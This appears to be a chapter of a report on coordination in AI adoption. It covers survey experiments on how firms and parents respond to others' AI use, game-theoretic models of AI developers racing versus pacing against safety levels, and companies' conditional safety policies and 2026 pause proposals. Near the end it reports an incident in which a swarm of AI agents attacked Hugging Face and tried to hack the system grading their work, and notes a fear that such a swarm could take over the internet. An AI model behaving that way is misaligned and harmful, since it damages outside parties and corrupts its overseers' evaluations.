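Companies that adopt AI at the same time as their competitors may be following them, or they may all be responding to the same events. If a supplier releases a better AI assistant for accountants, many accounting firms will buy it even if none of them cares what the others do. Even when rivals do influence each other, their adoption dates don't show how strong the influence was in each direction. Economists have recently avoided both problems with experiments. They tell a random half of surveyed firms how many of their competitors use AI, then compare the plans of the two halves.

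### How many firms use AI

In recent surveys, the share of firms using AI ranges from under a fifth to over two thirds, depending partly on what the surveys count. The European Central Bank (ECB) reports that about 70% of euro area firms use AI to some degree but only 7% call their use significant. *Innovation without borders*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, uses a slightly different sample and reports that 9% of firms used AI significantly at the end of 2025, 29% moderately and 32% very infrequently.

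Baumann and colleagues compare these figures with other estimates of how many firms use AI. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used it. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share is only about 18%, or 23% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28% of firms in Italy with at least 20 employees used AI in early 2025, up 14 percentage points in a year. The share had grown by 2.3 points a year between 2020 and 2024.

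The adoption share *x* in the threshold model could be 9% or 70% for the same economy, depending on how adoption is measured. A firm is under more pressure to adopt AI when a rival has rebuilt its customer service around it than when the rival's staff occasionally try a chatbot.

Firms also tend to underestimate how many of their competitors use AI. In the twelve EU countries that Baumann and colleagues studied, about 28% of firms had invested in AI by June 2025, but firms' guesses about similar firms in their own country were on average 14 percentage points too low. Italian firms underestimated their competitors' use of AI and robots by about 25 points. Those that received no correction expected only 19% of competitors to use either technology by 2027, although about half of them planned to use generative AI themselves by then. Many firms therefore expected to be ahead of their competitors,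 even though their plans were similar.

### How firms respond to news about their rivals

Cullen and colleagues ran their experiment as part of the Bank of Italy's 2025 business survey. About 3,000 firms guessed what share of their competitors, meaning firms of similar size in the same sector, were using AI, robots or both. A random half then received an estimate of that share based on the previous year's survey. All the firms said what share of competitors they expected to be using these technologies by 2027, and whether they planned to use each themselves.

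The firms that heard the figure were chosen at random, so a new product or a recession should affect both halves equally. The researchers illustrate the calculation with two firms that both underestimate their competitors' adoption by 10 points. One hears the true figure and raises its estimate by 8 points, which leaves it 2 points too low. If it then becomes 6 points more likely to adopt than the other firm, each extra point of expected adoption has raised its own probability of adopting by 6/8, or 0.75 points.

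The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected to adopt from 19.3% to 27.4%, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. Taking into account how wrong each firm had been, the researchers estimate that each extra percentage point of expected adoption raises a firm's own probability of using robots by 0.704 points. The estimates for AI were close to zero and not statistically significant, at 0.020 for predictive AI (which makes forecasts from data) and 0.066 for generative AI (which produces text and images).

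One weakness is that most firms could change their first guess after seeing the answer, and some apparently did. The researchers therefore replaced the guesses with predictions based on each firm's characteristics, using the relationship between characteristics and guesses among firms that were not shown the answer.

Baumann and colleagues ran a similar experiment at the end of 2025 with 3,316 firms, this time asking about AI alone. Half of the firms learned what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% among the rest.

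Some firms had been more wrong about their own country and others about the three large economies, so the researchers could separate the effects of domestic and foreign expectations. Each extra percentage point in the expected share of domestic competitors investing in AI raised the planned AI share of a firm's own investment by 0.57 percentage points. Expectations about foreign competitors had no significant effect, even though the researchers chose the largest economies to make such an effect as likely as possible.

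If firms respond mainly to domestic rivals, each country is more like a separate group with its own adoption share, and widespread adoption in one country won't necessarily spread to others. But more than half of the firms in this study had fewer than 15 workers, and many serve local customers, so the result may not hold for AI developers, which sell their models across borders.

### Why the results for AI differ

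The two studies measured different decisions, which may be why they seem to disagree about AI. The Italian study asked whether a firm would use AI at all, while the main result from the twelve-country study is about the share of its investment a firm would spend on AI. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether a firm planned to invest anything in AI, their estimate was 0.54, but the margin of error was so wide that this result was not significant either. The twelve-country study therefore shows that competitors' adoption makes firms plan to spend a larger share of their investment on AI, but neither study clearly shows that it brings in firms that would otherwise have stayed out.

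Cullen and colleagues suggest two reasons why Italian firms responded to news about competitors by planning for robots but not AI. About half already intended to use AI by 2027, which left fewer to persuade. Most firms using AI were also still experimenting, so matching a rival's AI may have seemed less urgent than matching its robots. Spending fits the second reason, since firms that used robots extensively typically put 15.5% of their investment into advanced technologies, compared with 4% for firms that used AI extensively. The figure the firms heard also combined AI with robots, and a manufacturer may have taken it mainly as news about robots.

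Both experiments recorded plans, which firms may not carry out. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) followed German firms for longer. The registered design (Menkhoff, 2024, *Firms' AI Adoption*) was to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups. Firms in the first group would receive no information, those in the second would hear about studies in which generative AI had raised productivity, and those in the third would hear how common AI was in their own industry. The information made firms more optimistic about AI's productivity. A year later, it had also made adoption more likely in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

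Menkhoff's result is the best evidence here that new information can change what firms do. It is weaker evidence that firms follow their rivals, because the effect on adoption came through beliefs about AI's productivity, and firms could also have revised those beliefs after hearing about the studies.

### Are the slopes steep enough for a tipping point?

A group can have a tipping point only if its response slope is above 1 over some range. This test works only if the slope relates the share of other firms adopting to a firm's own probability of adopting. The figure of 0.57 cannot be used for this test because it relates a share of firms to a share of a budget. If every firm that already invests in AI raised its AI budget, the share of firms investing in AI would not change.

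The table shows the estimates with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Experiment | What others do | What the firm plans | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Share using robots or AI | Use robots | 0.70 | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| Italy | Share using robots or AI | Use predictive AI | 0.02 | −0.46 to 0.50 |
| Italy | Share using robots or AI | Use generative AI | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.52 |
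| Twelve EU countries | Share of domestic firms investing in AI | Invest anything in AI | 0.54 | −0.22 to 1.31 |
| Twelve EU countries | Share of domestic firms investing in AI | AI share of investment | 0.57 | 0.24 to 0.90 |

If the slope for robots were 0.704 at every adoption share, there would be only one equilibrium and no tipping point. Suppose a subsidy persuades 5% of firms to buy robots. Another 0.704 × 5%, or 3.5%, then follow them, another 2.5% follow those firms, and so on. Adoption levels off after rising by a total of 5%/(1 − 0.704), or about 17% of firms, which is about 3.4 times the subsidy's direct effect.

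But the robot estimate is too imprecise to rule out tipping. At the bottom of its interval, firms' reactions multiply the subsidy's effect by only about 1.4, while at the top the slope is steep enough for adoption to spread by itself. Both Italian estimates for AI are low enough to rule out an average slope of 1. The twelve-country estimate for investing anything in AI is consistent with anything from no response to a slope above 1.

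Even a precise estimate of an average slope below 1 would not rule out a tipping point at some other adoption share. The Italian experiment raised average expectations from 19% to 27%, so it is weak evidence of how firms would respond to a rise from 50% to 60%. In the worked example with many actors, the slope was 2.5 between adoption shares of 20% and 60% and zero everywhere else. An experiment that raised that group's expectations from 5% to 15% would have found no response, although the group had a tipping point at one third.

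The robot slope could also be too low because it relates a firm's own use of robots to its competitors' use of either robots or AI. Suppose firms cared only about competitors' robots, and each one-point rise in the share of competitors using either technology came with only a 0.6-point rise in the share using robots. The slope for robots alone would then be 0.704/0.6, or about 1.2, which is enough for tipping.

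However, 0.704 measures how firms respond to the adoption they expect from competitors, and their expectations follow actual adoption only loosely. For each point by which Italian firms had underestimated competitors' adoption, correcting them raised their expectations by 0.34 points and their probability of planning to use robots by 0.24 points. If firms in everyday business update their expectations no more than this on news about rivals, the effective slope is 0.24, and firms' reactions to each other multiply an initial increase in adoption by only 1.3. Publicising adoption figures would bring the response closer to 0.704, and so could speed up adoption.

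### Competition or learning

Firms may adopt AI after their rivals do because they fear losing customers or because they take the rivals' adoption as evidence that AI works. Only the fear of losing customers could push a firm to adopt a technology it still considers dangerous.

Baumann and colleagues compared markets to separate the effect of learning from that of competition. A monopolist could still learn from other firms but would have no rivals, so if competition matters, firms should respond more strongly where there is more of it. The estimated differences fit that prediction, but each is smaller than its own standard error, so chance could easily explain them. The effect of domestic competitors was 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, and 0.84 for firms with lower sales and 0.43 for those with higher sales.

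The Italian result went in the opposite direction, with a robot slope of 0.57 in less concentrated markets and 0.73 in more concentrated ones, though this difference was not significant either. When Menkhoff's firms heard how many competitors used AI, those already using it cut their prices, which suggests competition. But those not yet using it became more optimistic about their own business, which is hard to explain by a fear of falling behind. The experiments with firms cannot yet show how much of the response comes from each cause.

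### Parents who would prefer that no student used AI

In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) studied people who may adopt AI despite thinking it harmful. Their main experiment asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Each parent answered four times, supposing that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI.

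One in a hundred participants received a real prize. The researchers took the parent's answer for the case closest to actual use in the state and compared it with a randomly drawn cash bonus. If the answer was higher, the parent got the subscription. Otherwise, the parent got the cash. Parents therefore had no reason to overstate or understate what the subscription was worth to them.

Parents' average willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every 10-point increase in other teenagers' use. As that use went from 20% to 80%, it rose by more than 60%, from roughly $17 to $28.

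All the parents read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students are using it. Half also read about a field experiment in which students with access to GPT scored almost 20% worse on quantitative reasoning when they later had to work without it. On average, parents who read about this experiment thought AI harmed students' thinking skills, while the others still thought it helped. Yet reading about it lowered willingness to pay by only 36 cents, which was not significant. Of the parents who had read about the harm, 57% would prefer that no student used AI, compared with 44% of the others.

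A second experiment, with 999 parents, left out the sentence about AI's benefits. This time, evidence of harm reduced willingness to pay by $4.22, from an average of about $22.50. It also made parents less sensitive to other teenagers' use. Each 10-point rise in that use added $1.41 to willingness to pay instead of $2.09. Parents may therefore ignore a warning mainly when they have just been reminded of what their child could miss, though the two experiments are not perfectly comparable because the second included British and Canadian parents.

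The researchers also tested whether parents were learning from other families' choices. They told 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, based on samples from their earlier surveys. Parents who heard the higher figure did not rate the AI product significantly better than those who heard the lower one, and were about as likely to prefer that no student used AI. This fits social pressure better than learning, although the test could have missed a small change in opinion.

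Parents' own explanations are weaker evidence of pressure. Among 458 parents who let their child use AI but would have preferred that no student used it, about 20% mentioned the risk of falling behind. This was the most common reason, but others said that their child used AI only under supervision or outside schoolwork, or that they could not control their child's use.

### What game are the parents playing?

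Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but some of their evidence fits an assurance game better. In a survey of 200 parents, a majority said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did. These parents don't want to give their child an advantage over others, so they might hold back if they could trust other families to do the same. The willingness to pay of about $17 when only 20% of teenagers use AI is evidence against this reading, since it suggests that many parents value AI even when most other children go without it.

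Comparing the parents' response with the tipping condition requires converting dollars into the share of parents who would buy. Suppose parents' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $60. A 10-point rise in other teenagers' use adds $1.83 to each valuation, which raises the valuations of about 3% of parents above any given price. The response slope is therefore about 0.3. It would exceed 1 only if nearly all valuations lay within about $18 of each other, but the paper's standard errors imply that they are spread about as widely as this example assumes. Demand for the subscription therefore probably has no tipping point, unless many valuations are close to its price.

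This calculation is only a rough guide, because the parents were responding to other teenagers' use of any AI tool, including free ones. Adoption by that measure was already almost complete, with about 94% of the American parents saying that their own teenager used AI. Close to half of those who had not read about the harm would still have preferred that no student used it, so nearly universal adoption is poor evidence that everyone wanted it, as with participation in Granovetter's riots.

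### From ordinary tools to dangerous capabilities

The firms and parents in these experiments were considering ordinary AI products. A parent can cancel a subscription after three months, and most of the harm would fall on the child using the product. Firms' main reasons for using little or no AI also had little to do with danger. In the twelve EU countries, the two most common obstacles for these firms were that AI did not seem useful and that they lacked the skills.

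A competitor's success can remove a firm's doubts about whether AI is useful, and it may ease a shortage of skills as more workers learn to use the technology. But if an AI developer holds back a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, a rival's success does not remove that reason.

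## When rival AI developers can slow down without being forced to

A developer that holds back a dangerous model gives up profit and may achieve little if its rivals press ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two rivals will both slow down without a government forcing them to. This depends on how large the danger is compared with the profit from going faster, and on how soon each would notice the other speeding up.

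### Earlier race models

In 2016 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a model in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, the team with the highest score wins, so each team has a reason to cut safety, which gives its competitors the same reason. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) restates the result for two states that know each other's capabilities. The leader's chance of using the technology without a disaster equals its lead divided by enmity, which measures how much a state minds losing and is at most 1. Giving up all safety is worth 1 point of lead. If enmity is 0.9, a state that leads by 0.45 accepts a 50% chance of disaster. If the two states are level, both give up all safety and disaster is certain. Each state chooses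 only once, so neither can slow down and see whether the other follows.

*To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into rounds. In each round, according to *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams either follow safety precautions or skip them to move faster, and they share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions earns nothing if its customers find out. However, as in the race experiments with people, a careless team risks disaster only for itself.

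In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that share the danger from a technology and can wait while they learn to use it more safely. A capable state that is behind a bitter enemy may cut corners because it has no other chance of winning. If so, the shared risk falls when that state catches up. When enmity is moderate, a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. Because the states are competing to be first to a single decisive advantage, the draft covers when one of them first uses the technology and does not address whether both could keep to a slower pace indefinitely.

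### A race against a moving safety level

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so racing for two units of time adds two units of capability. A safety level, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, so capability never gets ahead of safety.

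There is no danger while both firms are at or below the safety level. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The hazard is the rate at which this disaster occurs. A hazard of 0.9, for example, means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the safety level, and it may grow with that distance.

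A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate

exp(α*A* − β*B*),

so α measures how fast profit grows with a firm's own capability and β how fast it shrinks with the rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance equally. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

The hazard may change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number. The effective hazard, λ, is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the safety level worth the same as it actually is. For each unit of current profit, the two paths are then worth

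pacing: 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]

racing: 1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ].

### Three levels of danger

When both firms slow from racing to pacing, the growth rate of their profits falls by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and the hazard λ disappears. Pacing is therefore worth more to both if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β). If λ is smaller, either firm can race and guarantee itself more than pacing is worth, whatever its rival does, so they cannot settle on pacing permanently.

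A firm that slows down alone loses more profit growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps advancing and taking business from it. So if its rival always races, even a firm far ahead prefers to race as long as λ is below (1 − *g*)α.

| Effective hazard | Is racing in every situation an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cut-offs | Yes | Yes |
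| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

The middle region, where both outcomes are possible, is (1 − *g*)β wide. It covers a wider range of danger levels when a rival's progress hurts a firm more.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3, *g* is 1/2 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The hazard lies between the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1, so both pacing and racing are equilibria. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345. Each firm would earn 16% more if both paced, but neither can end a race by slowing down alone. If two firms start level and one keeps racing, the racing firm's capability alone determines the hazard, so the other would give up profit without reducing the hazard.

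For the same reason, the top region is less reassuring than it looks. Always racing stops being an equilibrium there only because a firm already ahead would gain by slowing down for a while. Fudenberg and Koh also show that if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, two firms that start even can end up racing no matter how great the danger.

### Why a leader waits only if its rival will stop

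A leader can reduce the danger by slowing down on its own, at least until its rival catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, which uses the numbers above, the leader has a capability of 0.20, equal to the safety level, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader drops to speed 1/2 while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Whether slowing was worthwhile depends on what the follower does next.

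| Leader's choice | Follower would pace after catching up | Follower would keep racing |
|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Slow down until the follower catches up | 0.370 | 0.340 |

If the leader slows down but the follower keeps racing, the leader gives up its lead for a short period of safety and must then race anyway. If the follower slows down too, the leader's sacrifice brings permanent safety. With these payoffs, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the follower will do the same.

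A longer lead makes waiting less attractive, because the leader has more to give up and must wait longer. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a lead of 0.2, the leader would wait only if it were at least 48% confident that the follower would pace. With a lead above 0.29, it would keep racing even if it were certain of this. Close rivals therefore find it easier to slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas they take the greatest risks in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see and respond to each other's moves.

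If the follower expects the leader to pace, it does better by pacing too, which is worth 0.40, than by starting a race, which is worth 0.345. The firms can also support pacing with a threat such as the GRIM rule, under which they race forever after any departure. If the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)α, this threat works exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

Cooperation between the firms does not always make the world safer. When the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and *r* + λ is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that pays both firms more than pacing does. The firms take turns, with one racing beyond the safety level while the other waits. They are cooperating successfully, but disaster can still happen. (The example above does not meet this condition, because its firms are too impatient.)

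### Faster safety work, patience and late starts

Faster safety progress favors pacing because firms give up less growth by keeping to the safety level. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing is impossible if *g* is below 0.1, and always racing stops being an equilibrium if *g* is above 0.55. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above safety, a racing equilibrium can exist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do, because the firms then pull away from the safety level so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

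Patience also favors pacing when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the two cut-offs.

Firms that are already beyond the safety level may have waited too long to slow down. If they pause, they forgo growth, and their existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms will pause together only if they are less than about 0.06 above the safety level, a distance they would cover in 0.12 units of time if they raced. In the example's original version, where the hazard rises steadily from zero, they have about ten times as much room. The time left for voluntary restraint therefore depends heavily on how suddenly the danger appears, which is hard to know in advance.

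### How long a developer can race in secret

So far, each firm has seen its rival's moves immediately. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time *L* before the firm deploys it. The capability earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race unseen for *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even after its rival starts racing.

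The value of doing this is easiest to calculate with a constant hazard of 0.9. While the rival is still pacing, the cheater's profit grows at α − β*g* = 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate of 3 and adding the hazard gives 2.4, the rate at which its profits fall in present value. Once the rival is racing too, the rate is 3 − 1 + 0.9 = 2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *e*^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + *e*^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

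The first term is the profit earned before the rival responds, and the second is the profit earned afterwards. With no delay, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as an open race. As the delay grows, its value approaches 1/2.4, or 0.417, which is more than the 0.40 from pacing. The two are equal when *e*^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, which gives

*L\** = ln(1/0.232)/2.4 ≈ 0.61.

Pacing is an equilibrium exactly when the delay is at most 0.61 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh prove this rule for hazards that stay below (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 here. A constant hazard of 0.9 meets that condition, but a hazard that keeps rising with distance does not.

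The longest delay that pacing can survive rises quickly with the danger.

| Constant hazard | Value of racing | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any |

Patience helps here even when the hazard is constant, because a cheater earns its extra profit early and bears the consequences later. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the longest delay to 0.98, while raising the rate to 5 cuts the delay to 0.35. Secrecy is more damaging when safety progress is slower. If *g* were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the longest delay would be 0.25.

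These limits assume that each firm is sure its rival will pace unless provoked. Suppose instead that two evenly matched firms must each choose between racing from the start and pacing until they see the other race. A firm that paces while its rival races in secret falls behind permanently. The payoffs for a hazard of 0.9 show how confident a firm must be that its rival will pace before it does the same.

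| Delay before a rival's racing is visible | Confidence needed to pace |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any chance at all |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.61 | 100% |

By the equal-chance test described earlier, racing becomes the safer choice once the delay exceeds about 0.13, roughly a fifth of the longest delay at which pacing remains an equilibrium. Developers that do not already trust each other would therefore need much earlier warning than *L\** implies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators.

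### When more information makes a race worse

Knowing how capable a rival is differs from seeing whether it has sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues study knowledge of capability in a race where two states choose their safety levels once. Unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, they let luck affect who wins. Their decisiveness parameter sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead in performance has about a 65% chance.

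When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut safety to get ahead. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness lowers the risk of disaster if decisiveness is below about 6 and raises it above that. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms benefit from openness because they can respond to what they see. If two developers were told once that they were level but couldn't observe what the other did next, both might hurry.

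Trust also affects whether better monitoring helps. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can each stop but cannot restart. If the firms are rational and each immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard outweighs what a lone leader would gain by continuing. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. But if firms learn very slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

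Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can make matters worse when trust is intermediate, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Even faster detection makes early stopping an equilibrium again.

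### Disagreement about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume in both papers that the firms agree on the hazard. In the numerical example, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.4 expects at least 1/2.4 = 0.417 from racing, whatever its rival does, and only 0.40 from pacing. It will race even if its rival correctly believes the hazard is 0.9 and is willing to pace. Since the most capable firm determines the danger for everyone, a single optimistic developer can prevent restraint.

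Firms could narrow such disagreements by sharing evidence, but a warning may also reveal how advanced the sender is. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability. Publishing the proof helps others defend themselves. It also makes the rival more worried about the danger but more inclined to think the laboratory is ahead, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Ding points out that OpenAI has reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

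Suppose 60% of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and a rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the sender of a warning is at least 50% likely to be advanced. If the rival sped up after every warning, many advanced laboratories would keep quiet because they have the most to lose. Warnings would then come mostly from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would no longer gain by speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival therefore speeds up only some of the time. If an advanced laboratory loses 2 when the rival speeds up, a less advanced one loses 1, and publishing is worth 2 to either, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings.

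Publishing warnings can be safer than keeping them secret. Ding shows that if a laboratory publishes only to reduce the risk of an accident that would harm it too, its voluntary warnings lower that risk overall, even after accounting for how its rival responds. If the laboratory also gets an outside reward for publishing, its warnings may do more harm than good.

Developers can also learn about a danger by watching what happens to others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay deployment to benefit from their rivals' experiments. They also find that the opposite problem, a race to deploy too early, is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

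### More developers and safety work that responds

With more than two developers, a leader that slows down has to expect several rivals to stop, and each rival bears a smaller part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

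| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of competition so that three laboratories would reproduce them. Gan also assumed that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, so the rise in the table comes entirely from the laboratories' incentives. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which included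 up to five laboratories.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources toward speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose on average if anyone succeeds. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In their model, adding a government project that puts safety before speed can make private competitors more cautious.

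Whether one firm's restraint spreads also depends on how many rivals it has. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the ratio of the prize to the other value each laboratory has at stake. When one laboratory slows slightly, its rivals also slow if this ratio is above *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of laboratories, and speed up if it is below. The threshold is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 8 for four, so a single rival always slows in response, but rivals in a larger group may speed up.

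Gan's results also qualify Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress favors pacing. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the three laboratories kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. They go faster because better safety work makes each extra bit of speed less risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safety can move firms from racing to pacing because firms can watch each other and react. Gan's laboratories each choose one speed for the whole period, so none of them can slow down on condition that the others do.

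## Attempts by AI companies to hold back together

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be verifiable and include all key developers, and governments were to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They asked for joint restraint, as in an assurance game, and did not expect any company to stop alone.

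No leading developer paused in response to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Elon Musk signed it but announced a new AI developer, xAI, in July. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense at the time. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently as agents, so developers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. A developer with this view would see little reason to pause even if all its rivals did, so assurances about rivals would not have persuaded it.

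### Company rules that depend on rivals

Developers have since made their own safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge that it is changing its requirements, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's threshold for considering weaker safeguards is therefore a single rival company.

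Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. The company wrote that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations in the field adopted similar ones, but did not specify how many.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause alone if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its February 2026 policy, whose warning about pausing alone is quoted in the first section, replaced that promise with a narrower one. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition depends on Anthropic's place in the race, not on how many rivals have adopted risky AI. If several companies were nearly level, each could conclude that it wasn't the leader and that such a condition didn't require it to delay.

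Clauses like OpenAI's let the least careful developer bring down everyone else's standards. If one company released a dangerous system with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to just above that level, and Google DeepMind would then see two companies with weaker protection instead of one. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the careless rival limits how far its safeguards can drop, but it offers little protection if that rival has none.

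### The promises of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, but they did not commit any company to slowing down.

The statement could still change beliefs. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A worried researcher at one company could now see the names of worried researchers at the others. But the signatories also described intense pressure on companies not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI said that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Researchers at these companies therefore learned both that their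 rivals were worried and that their rivals expected to keep going.

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

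Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and training and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

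Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by late November.

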